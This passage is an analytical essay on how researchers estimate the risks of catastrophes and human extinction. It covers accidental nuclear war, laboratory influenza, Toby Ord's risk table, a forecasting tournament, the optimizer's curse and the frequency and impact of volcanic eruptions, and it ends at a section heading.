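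In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, so they needed a rate for crises between the two countries, which they took from Hellman's count. Their most likely value was one crisis in 50 years, and their upper limit was three. With 90% confidence, they put the annual probability of accidental war between 0.001% and 7%, a 7,000-fold range. Rowe and Beard worry that policymakers will ignore the risk because the range is so wide, even though an upper bound of 7% a year is a reason to pay more attention.

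A fault tree needs detailed knowledge of the system, and it leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. It also handles failures with a common cause poorly. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, the tree gives a one in 10,000 chance that both fail. If the same power cut disables both, the real figure could be close to one in 100. Bayesian networks, a more general kind of diagram, can represent such connections, but Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet applied them directly to existential risk.

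### Opinion surveys

Surveys can produce probability estimates without data on the hazard. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers included 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt".

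Averaging many people's guesses cancels out their errors if the errors are independent. People at the same conference may have read the same books and talked to each other, so they may all be wrong in the same way. Multiplying median estimates can also give a different answer from the median overall risk. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 10%, 50% and 90%, in that order. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but multiplying each expert's two estimates gives overall risks of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

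A published opinion may not be a forecast. The list of climate claims includes a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century, from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Stern needed a figure for a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits, and wasn't predicting extinction from warming. Rowe and Beard believe he chose a figure that his audience wouldn't find too low.

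Difficulty of measurement poorly explains why social conditions lack probability estimates, because surveys need no records. Anyone who can ask for the probability that superintelligence kills everyone can also ask for the probability that international cooperation collapses. The more likely reason, as with the lists of catastrophes, is a habit of thinking about hazards separately. The collapse of cooperation is also harder to define, since cooperation can weaken without clearly ending on any date.

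Sometimes an expert's answer about a hazard reflects a belief about the response to it. Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many at first rejected the idea. After he described what such a disease would have to be like, only one still called it impossible, because the expert believed public health measures would always be enough to stop it. An analyst who recorded only a probability of zero would miss that this expert was making a claim about governments and hospitals.

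### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

Two estimates of the danger from influenza research used the same method but reached very different results. Some virologists alter avian influenza so that it spreads more easily between mammals, to learn how a pandemic strain might arise. Critics fear that a worker could catch the altered virus and start a pandemic. Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads.

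Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who called in 2014 for a moratorium on the research, used accident records from laboratories with the second-highest level of biological security. One set of records had four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. Another had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. Simple models of how an outbreak spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would escape control. Using the second infection rate, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that the research has a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of causing a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

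Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did such research, replied in 2015 that these records barely reflected the special precautions in the laboratories concerned. He reduced the probabilities to allow for each precaution, including vaccination of the staff. He put the chance of infection at below one in ten million per worker-year, and the chance that an infection would spread at 2.5 to 30 in a million. By these estimates, a spreading infection would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years.

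Beard and colleagues put the gap between the two results at over seven orders of magnitude, a factor of more than ten million. If we compare the figures for each worker-year, it's even larger:

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker becomes infected in a year | 1% | Below 0.00001% | At least 100,000 |
| Infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | About 1,700 to 240,000 |

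The main disagreement is over whether ordinary high-security laboratories are a fair guide to the ones that do this research, not over the multiplication. There is also disagreement over whether precautions fail independently. Fouchier's method treats each precaution as a further reduction in risk, but a tired or careless worker may neglect several on the same day, and one power cut can disable two safeguards. Accident records already include the effects of tired and careless workers because they count what actually happened.

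Fouchier was right that the records can't show the benefit of precautions those laboratories lacked. But he had to fill much of that gap with assumptions. He conceded that the size of one safety improvement was unknown, then assumed it was at least tenfold. Confirming an infection rate of one in ten million would take tens of millions of worker-years of records, so his final figure seems much too confident. The case also shows that measurability bias can exaggerate a risk, because the benefit of safety precautions may be hard to measure.

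### Missing catastrophes and near misses

Another problem with any estimate from history is that nobody survives to record an extinction. If 1,000 planets each had an intelligent species with a 50% chance of dying out in any period of 100,000 years, about 125 species would be left after 300,000 years. Scientists on all 125 planets would find no extinction of their own species in the record, but they would be wrong to infer that the risk is low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

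The effect depends on the size of the disaster, since small eruptions and ordinary epidemics leave survivors who can record them. Lunar craters are a useful check on the asteroid rate partly because impacts on the Moon don't kill people on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the effect when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments, but according to Beard and colleagues, most researchers ignore it.

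Rare events can be missing from a short record even when they would leave plenty of survivors. Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, recommends adding near misses to the data. Beard and colleagues illustrate the idea with an asteroid that has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. There is a 67% chance of seeing no impact in a century, in which case an analyst who counts only impacts would estimate a rate of zero. But if we ignore Earth's gravity, an asteroid is 100 times as likely to come within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre as to hit the planet. Observers should therefore see about 40 such passes in the century, and dividing by 100 gives the correct expected number of impacts, 0.4.

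Carl Lundgren applied similar reasoning to nuclear war. He concluded in 2013 that the chance of a nuclear war during the first 66 years of the nuclear age had been 61%, or about 1.4% a year on average. That annual figure is nearly three times the top of Hellman's range, though Hellman considered only one route to war.

Near misses are harder to use for nuclear war than for asteroid impacts because analysts can't use geometry to convert them into a rate. A false alarm may end harmlessly because an officer doubts it, and the analyst has to judge how often other officers would have done the same. Near misses are still more useful than a count of past nuclear exchanges, which is zero and leaves out the officer's decision.

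### Why the easiest methods are common

Beard and colleagues rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well it uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what the evidence leaves open. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results help people choose policies. These are some of the ratings:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
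|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

Beard and colleagues' ratings are informal. Two years earlier, Rowe and Beard had rated extrapolation high for rigour and a single person's opinion high for handling uncertainty. But the two methods in the table that Beard and colleagues now rate high for accessibility are both popular and score low on almost everything else. They also rated purely philosophical arguments about how long humanity is likely to last as highly accessible, but very low on the other three criteria. Some of the weakness in the published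 numbers may therefore come more from small budgets than from a preference for measurable things.

Reputation is another cause, because researchers who admit to uncertainty may seem less credible, and those who explain their reasoning make their mistakes easier to find. Beard and colleagues found that poor estimates stay in circulation even where better ones exist. They recommend structured expert elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons.

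### Analysis without a number

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum (2020) agreed with much of the review but put less weight on the numbers. He wrote that decision-makers often care less about the probability estimate than about the analysis behind it and what they can learn from it. He also warned that quick, simple quantification is tempting and that its flaws are easy to overlook. Better analysis takes more work, and decision-makers may still not use it.

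Baum and two colleagues extended the fault tree for accidental war to all the important ways in which a nuclear war could start between any of the relevant states. Beard and colleagues left this work out of the 67 claims in their review because it didn't calculate an overall probability. That was reasonable, since they were collecting numbers, but anyone who uses the list as a guide to what researchers know about nuclear war will miss an analysis broader than most of those on the list.

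In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress called for an assessment of global catastrophic risk. RAND (2024), a research organisation that often works for the government, carried it out. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and AI. All six are hazards rather than social conditions such as weak government. Because Congress called for the assessment, the list probably reflects what worried legislators at least as much as what researchers could measure.

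RAND gave estimates of likelihood and consequences "where feasible". For each hazard it also described the causes, the uncertainties and whether the risk was likely to change over the next decade. Hazards with a long physical record are therefore more likely to get a number. This avoids invented figures, but a busy reader may remember the hazards that have numbers and forget the others. RAND's main finding was that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably continue to increase over the next decade. Adding up probabilities can't establish that if some are missing, so the finding must depend partly on the descriptions of each risk's causes.

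## Rankings of existential risks: Ord's table and a forecasting tournament

The best-known ranking of existential risks is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance that each risk would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, counting an unrecoverable dystopia as one. Readers can compare his estimates with each other because they all cover the same period and outcome, whereas the 67 published estimates came from many people who defined the outcome differently.

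| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
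| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All risks together** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, close to Ord's total of one in six. The top four rows make up 98% of the sum, and none has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Asteroids have the best such record but contribute almost nothing. A simple preference for measurable hazards would have roughly reversed the order.

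### How Ord made the estimates

Ord based his estimate of the risk from natural hazards on how long humans have survived, which is about 2,000 centuries. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he explains that the natural risk can't be as high as 1% a century, because humans would have had to survive it 2,000 times in a row. The chance of that is about one in 540 million. If the risk were one in 2,000 a century, the chance would be 37%, and our survival would be unsurprising. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he treats one in 2,000 as roughly the highest risk consistent with the record. His best guess for all natural risks together was one in 10,000.

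This method includes vulnerability and response without measuring either. Humans may have survived because huge disasters are rare or because people coped with them, and the record reflects both. It also covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet. But *Democratising Risk* points out that the method assumes people are no more vulnerable now than in the Stone Age. Ord thinks they are less vulnerable, since they live on many continents and grow many crops. However, a city that imports its food could starve in a disaster that a band of hunters would have survived.

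The record is also much shorter for collapse than for extinction. Farming is only about 120 centuries old, so by the same reasoning we can only say that the chance of a natural disaster permanently ending it is probably below one in 120 per century. Ord left naturally arising pandemics out of the calculation because human activity has changed how easily diseases start and spread.

New technologies have no such record. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this leaves us without comparable evidence that their risks are low, though it doesn't show that they are high. His figures for these risks are personal judgements, and he warned readers not to take them as "completely objective". He said that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

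In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) found that margin surprisingly narrow and thought that even the order of magnitude might still be uncertain after years of research. One reader replied that the margin may come from rounding. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten, his actual estimate could differ from the printed one by a factor of up to about 3.2. MichaelA also couldn't tell whether the AI row covers only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that obey a malicious owner or upset the balance between nuclear powers.

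Ord says in the book that his figures allow for people taking the risks more seriously in future, and would be higher if he had assumed business as usual. Each row therefore includes a judgement about how people will respond to the risk, but the reader can't see how much that judgement lowers the number.

### What changed by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had risen in some ways and fallen in others. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much. *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a later interview in The Generalist, still gives his estimate of the total risk as roughly one in six.

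The climate risk fell partly because emissions were on a lower path than the worst scenario and partly because scientists had narrowed their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The nuclear risk rose because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the main arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn.

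In the book, Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear danger, but during COVID-19 he saw that unity last only a few months before people divided along national and political lines. He also thought the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control had performed worse than their reputations suggested. Ord clearly considers politics and institutions when he thinks about risk, but his table can't show changes of this size, because a risk of one in 1,000 could double and still round to the same figure.

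### Great-power war

Ord's table has no row for war between great powers because he treats it as a risk factor, not a direct risk. A direct risk is one that could itself destroy humanity's potential. He measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were absent, and in the book he guessed that it would fall by about a tenth without great-power war. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. That is about 17 times his figure for either nuclear war or climate change, and it would rank fifth in the table.

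Ord has a good reason not to give great-power war its own row. The other rows already include the catastrophes it could cause, so an extra row would count them twice. Even if every nuclear catastrophe came from a great-power war, the nuclear row would account for only 0.1 of the 1.7 percentage points, so most of the risk must be in the rows for AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies.

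The row is missing because Ord's table divides the total risk by the immediate cause of the catastrophe. Measurability can't explain the omission, since Ord did produce a number. Even so, someone who reads only the table may see nuclear war at one in 1,000 and conclude that peace between the great powers matters far less than Ord thinks it does.

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), by a researcher who had studied the subject for the charity Founders Pledge, gives a more detailed calculation. It estimates about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100, about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war. The author expects some of the probabilities behind these figures to change tenfold with more research.

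The researcher describes three ways in which rivalry could lead to catastrophe:

- A war could kill everyone or damage civilisation beyond recovery.
- A war could leave the survivors too weak to withstand a later disaster.
- Tension could do harm without a war, by making countries less willing to cooperate and quicker to build dangerous weapons.

poppinfresh left the effects of tension out of the numerical model because they were too uncertain. This is a plain case of an analyst omitting something because it is hard to quantify. It may not bias the result, since tension could also lower the risk. Countries that distrust each other may adopt different policies and so avoid all making the same mistake, and they may invest more in defences. But the figure of 1% to 2% leaves out much of what makes rivalry a risk factor. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives 0.05% to 2% for the next century,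 a fortyfold range, and counts only catastrophes directly due to war.

### The objection to ranking AI above climate change

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody knows enough about human society to separate direct risks from risk factors. Economists struggle to forecast output a year ahead, and historians can't say whether a single global catastrophe would change humanity's long-term course. Their example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which doesn't seem to threaten humanity directly. If the spraying were offsetting a lot of warming and a war or solar storm stopped it for years, temperatures would rise very fast. The danger depends on how much warming the spraying offsets and on what else goes wrong.

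Cremer and Kemp also think the distinction favours speculative risks. To count something as a direct risk, a researcher has to describe how it could kill everyone or end humanity's prospects. People can imagine many ways a machine that nobody has built could do this, and no evidence yet rules them out. Climate scientists have far more evidence, which limits the scenarios they can propose. Cremer and Kemp think this is why researchers often rank AI above climate change. They quote Ord's admission that the case for AI risk is the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

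The bias they describe favors hazards that are harder to measure. Their complaint that the field concentrates on hazards and neglects exposure and vulnerability is closer to the usual charge of measurability bias, but they don't blame measurement for that either. They suggest that many writers assume dangerous technology will arrive whatever anyone does, so reducing people's exposure to it seems pointless. They add that existential risk researchers are often more willing to stop dangerous biological research than to slow down AI.

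Ord's defenders can reply that a ranking needs an estimate for every risk. Leaving AI out because it has no historical record would in practice treat its risk as zero, which would also be a bias in favour of what can be measured. Every new technology starts without a record, so an analyst who insisted on one in 1940 would have left out nuclear weapons.

Natural hazards with long records also rank low for a reason unrelated to measurability bias. If such a hazard easily caused extinction, humans would probably not have survived long enough to study it. This record has lowered Ord's estimates for asteroids and volcanoes, but no similar record has lowered his estimate for AI.

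This reply works less well for nuclear war and climate change, because humans have lived with both for only a short time. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that one reason he hadn't rated nuclear war higher was that scientists knew of no route from a war with current arsenals to human extinction. Cremer and Kemp object to this test. They think the account of how AI would cause extinction is also far from complete, so analysts should not count a missing route against one hazard and overlook it in another.

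Cremer and Kemp propose asking instead how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the world's other weaknesses. Ord measures risk factors in much the same way, and answering the question takes at least as much knowledge of society as drawing the distinction they reject. They still disagree with Ord, mainly about publishing numbers. They want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking, and they worry that lay readers will mistake a figure like one in six for a scientific result. They would accept a description of plausible pathways instead, but a funder with a limited budget would still have to decide which pathway to work on first.

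### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table contains one person's judgements. To see whether other people would agree, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran a tournament from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023. The participants were 80 experts, most of them specialists in a particular risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

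The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group. Next, experts and superforecasters worked together in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The organisers had no practical way to reward accurate forecasts about extinction in 2100.

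These were the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Ord's ratio was 100, though he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. The superforecasters put extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

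So AI's high place in the ranking doesn't depend on Ord alone, or entirely on the effective altruism movement, since only 9% of superforecasters had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 42% of experts. The tournament is still weaker evidence than it looks, because its organisers had chosen AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks as the main subjects.

Some results suggest that the forecasts reflect people's general outlook as well as evidence about each hazard. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. Very few people changed their minds, despite months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade others. The experts who finished were also an unusual group. About half of the original experts dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters), and one reader of the results suggested that experts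 who join such a tournament may be unusually open to strange ideas.

How a question is asked can matter even more. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, described by titotal, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this.

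### What a forecaster can be asked

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a test that anyone could apply. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A decline that killed 15% of humanity over 30 years would probably not count as a catastrophe. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as neither if few people died, although it would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

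In the forecasting tournament, the need to measure affected which outcomes people studied more than which hazards, since the organisers could write a precise question about extinction from AI despite the lack of data. Precise questions also have an advantage over Ord's table, because two forecasters who disagree about one are at least disagreeing about the same event.

The tournament also included dozens of questions with earlier deadlines, so that the Forecasting Research Institute could compare participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people most worried about AI also made the best short-term forecasts, that would be some reason to trust their forecasts for 2100. But the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about what would happen later, and those forecasts will be scored too late to help decide whom to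 trust.

In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no clear relationship with people's estimates of existential risk. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given roughly a 2% chance, and experts roughly 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The error is a reason to rely less on superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI will progress, but strong mathematical ability does not by itself make a system likely to cause human extinction.

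The bonus for predicting other people's forecasts partly substitutes for waiting to see whether the forecasts come true. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may just have been closer to ordinary opinion, which the bonus rewards.

### The optimizer's curse

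The optimizer's curse tends to inflate the top estimate in a ranking, especially where the evidence is poor. titotal gives an example in which threat A has a true extinction risk of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. An analyst estimates A at 2% and B at 1.1%, and so wrongly ranks A first.

The usual correction is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the analyst would have expected before looking at the particular threat. Because the probabilities differ so widely, it is easier to work with powers of ten. On this scale −2 means one in 100 and −5 means one in 100,000. The corrected estimate is

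prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how much threats typically differ, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. A large *e* makes *w* small and moves the estimate most of the way back to the prior.

Suppose the prior has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates a speculative threat at −2, with an error of 2, and a better-documented threat at −3, with an error of 0.5, so the speculative threat initially looks ten times as dangerous. Its weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its corrected value is −5 + 0.2 × 3 = −4.4, or about one in 25,000. The documented threat has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and a corrected value of −5 + 0.8 × 2 = −3.4, or about one in 2,500, so after correction it looks ten times as dangerous as the speculative one.

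These corrected values are medians. The expected values are higher, because a probability that might be ten times larger or ten times smaller than its median has a mean above the median. The difference is greater for the speculative threat, which is still the more uncertain of the two. Its expected value is about 0.0003, compared with 0.0007 for the documented threat, so the order also reverses for expected values, but they differ by a factor of only about two.

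The result depends on the prior, as these alternatives show:

| Prior mean and standard deviation | Median, speculative | Median, documented | Expected value, speculative | Expected value, documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and 1 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| −4 and 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| −3 and 1 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| −5 and 2 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

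With a standard deviation of 1, the documented threat has the higher expected value only if the prior mean is below about −4.5, or one in 30,000. With a mean of −5, it does so only if the standard deviation is below about 1.2. The medians are less sensitive to the prior, but someone choosing where to spend money would usually care about expected values. The correction lowers both estimates under three of the four priors. Under the fourth, which has a mean of −3, it lowers only the other estimate, because the documented one already equals the prior. Whether the order changes depends on a prior for which there is almost no evidence. Humanity's long survival supports a low prior for natural hazards but is little help in choosing one for new technologies.

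titotal ran a simulation with 100 threats, most of them very unlikely to cause extinction, and typical errors of a factor of 100. The estimate for the top threat was usually tens of thousands of times too high. With ten threats, closer to the number in Ord's table, the figure was about 1,000. In another version, half the threats were speculative, with errors of a factor of 100, and half were grounded, with errors of a factor of ten. The leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading grounded one, but the grounded one was really about four times as dangerous. Ord's ratio of 100 between AI and nuclear war is smaller than 175, so errors of this kind could in principle account for all of it.

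One reader objected that the simulation makes the true risks too similar and the errors too large, and that these choices fully explain the result. When titotal reran it with a wider spread of true risks and smaller errors, the top threat was still overestimated more than a hundredfold. But the simulation also assumes that very dangerous threats are rare, and someone who thinks advanced AI is one of them has no reason to accept that assumption. Ord may also have already allowed for the weakness of the evidence when he chose one in 10. If so, correcting his figure again would make it too low.

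Another reader argued that people identified AI as a danger through arguments about the technology, often before anyone ranked it against other threats. An estimate for a threat chosen this way would be less affected by the curse. In the original article, titotal had argued that people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because others had ranked AI as a serious threat, and that later researchers may have copied the first ones' mistakes. The tournament can't show who is right, because its organisers chose the subjects after AI had become prominent.

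A very uncertain estimate may still justify funding research. Research could change the estimate for a speculative threat by a factor of 100, while the same effort might barely change the estimate for an asteroid impact. A funder could therefore spend more on studying AI than asteroids without accepting Ord's figure of one in 10.

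## Volcanic eruptions: eruption size and social vulnerability

Supervolcanoes rank low in Ord's table, at one in 10,000 per century, and are among the few hazards there with a long physical record. Geologists can work out the size and date of a large eruption from the deposits it left, but the harm also depends on what people have built near the volcano and how well they cope with losing it.

Volcanologists usually measure an eruption's size on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. From VEI 2 upwards, each step means about ten times as much erupted material. A VEI 8 eruption, or super-eruption, produces at least 1,000 cubic kilometres.

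### How often large eruptions occur

When geologists estimate eruption rates by counting past eruptions, the result depends on the period they choose. Deposits from small eruptions don't last, so a long record misses most of them, whereas very large eruptions are so rare that a short record may contain none. *The frequency of explosive volcanic eruptions in Southeast Asia* therefore uses, for each eruption size, the period that gives the highest frequency.

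Records also miss large eruptions. According to *Global database of large magnitude explosive eruptions for magnitude-frequency analysis*, an eruption of magnitude 8 before 1 AD has only a 40% chance of appearing in the record, and one of magnitude 6 has a 20% chance. (Magnitude is a similar scale to the VEI, based on mass instead of volume.)

Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, combined two databases containing 9,517 eruptions. For each size, he looked for a period over which the count rises steadily, which suggests that the record is nearly complete. For VEI 8 the period is just over two million years and contains fewer than 30 eruptions. His rates imply the following averages:

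| VEI | Minimum volume (km³) | Average interval | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.8 years | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 14 years | 99.9% |
| 6 | 10 | 72 years | 75% |
| 7 | 100 | 2,800 years | 3.5% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 78,000 years | 0.13% |

The last column uses Papale's finding that the intervals follow an exponential distribution. If the average interval is *T* years, the chance of at least one eruption in a century is 1 − e^(−100/*T*), however long ago the last one happened.

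Papale deliberately used the databases without correcting for missing eruptions. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, did allow for them, and estimated one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That is a chance of about 0.6% per century, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. They used only the last 100,000 years, for which geologists have probably found nearly all the eruptions, according to the news report *Volcanic ‘super-eruptions’ more frequent than thought*.

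Papale's average of 78,000 years is well outside that range. The two results would agree if his two-million-year record contained only about one in five of the super-eruptions that happened. An older study, *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (2004), found a 1% chance of an eruption of this scale in the next 460 to 7,200 years, which implies an average interval of about 46,000 to 720,000 years.

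Geologists also disagree about whether smaller eruptions are a guide to the largest. Papale found that a single power law fits explosive eruptions from VEI 3 upwards, and he infers that similar processes produce all of them. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* reports a model that works up to magnitude 7 but predicts a maximum size smaller than some known eruptions. The researchers concluded that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. If they are right, even a complete record of ordinary eruptions would not be enough to determine how often super-eruptions occur.

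### Smaller eruptions near critical infrastructure

Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argue in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* that volcanologists have concentrated too much on eruption size. Volcanologists have usually assumed that a bigger eruption is more likely to cause a global catastrophe. The VEI 7 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 fits this assumption, because its sulphur cooled the planet and crops failed across Europe. Mani and colleagues argue that modern trade has weakened the connection between size and catastrophe. Shipping lanes, undersea cables, flight routes and factories now cluster in a few places, some close to volcanoes capable of VEI 3 to 6 eruptions. An eruption there could close a port or cut a cable, and the disruption could then spread to businesses around the world that depend on that port or cable.

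Their main evidence is a comparison of two eruptions. In 2010 Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a VEI 4 eruption, closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times larger in 1991 but cost about $740 million in 2021 prices. Mani and colleagues list seven "pinch points" where they think an eruption could do the most damage:

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
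|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group | Factories making over 90% of the most advanced computer chips |
| China and North Korea | Paektu | Busy flight routes from Seoul to Japan, shipping |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal, Mayon and others | At least 17 undersea cables, shipping |
| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | A route for 40% of world trade, flights |
| Mediterranean | Vesuvius, Santorini, Campi Flegrei | Cables, ports, access to the Suez Canal |
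| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak | Ports and airports around Seattle |

An earthquake in 2006 gave some idea of what could happen in the Luzon Strait. It set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables, and Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the damage. The disruption hurt financial markets but did not cause anything close to a global catastrophe.

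Mani and colleagues did not estimate the chance of an eruption at any of the seven sites, the chance that the damage would spread worldwide, or the number of deaths. They quote another team's estimates of economic losses over five years, up to $2.51 trillion for a VEI 6 eruption at Merapi and $7.63 trillion for one at Rainier. Even the higher figure is below Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe and less than 2% of what the world economy produces in five years. But the Merapi model included only the cost of disrupted flights, so damage to ports and cables would add to its total.

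The argument is more convincing if a global catastrophe means serious damage to human welfare around the world, which is roughly the definition Mani and colleagues use. A long shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories could meet that definition. It is much harder to see how the same shutdown would kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why volcanologists had paid so little attention to these sites, since cables are easy to count and the number of seats on a flight route is easy to look up. A more likely reason is that volcanologists study volcanoes, while other specialists study trade and communications. How far a failure would spread is much harder to measure, and Mani and colleagues didn't measure it either.

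For convenience, volcanologists often measure exposure by counting the people who live within 10, 30 or 100 km of a volcano. *How well do concentric radii approximate population exposure to volcanic hazards?* (Biass, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) compares these counts with simulated eruptions at 40 volcanoes in Indonesia and the Philippines. Gede-Pangrango, near Jakarta, has the most people within 100 km, and Merapi ranks seventh. In the simulations, however, Merapi almost always endangered more people than Gede-Pangrango, because the city near Merapi, though smaller than Jakarta, is closer to the volcano and to the usual path of its ash. Neither method counts people who live far away but depend on something near the volcano, such as workers at a European car maker that needs Taiwanese chips.

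### Three probabilities

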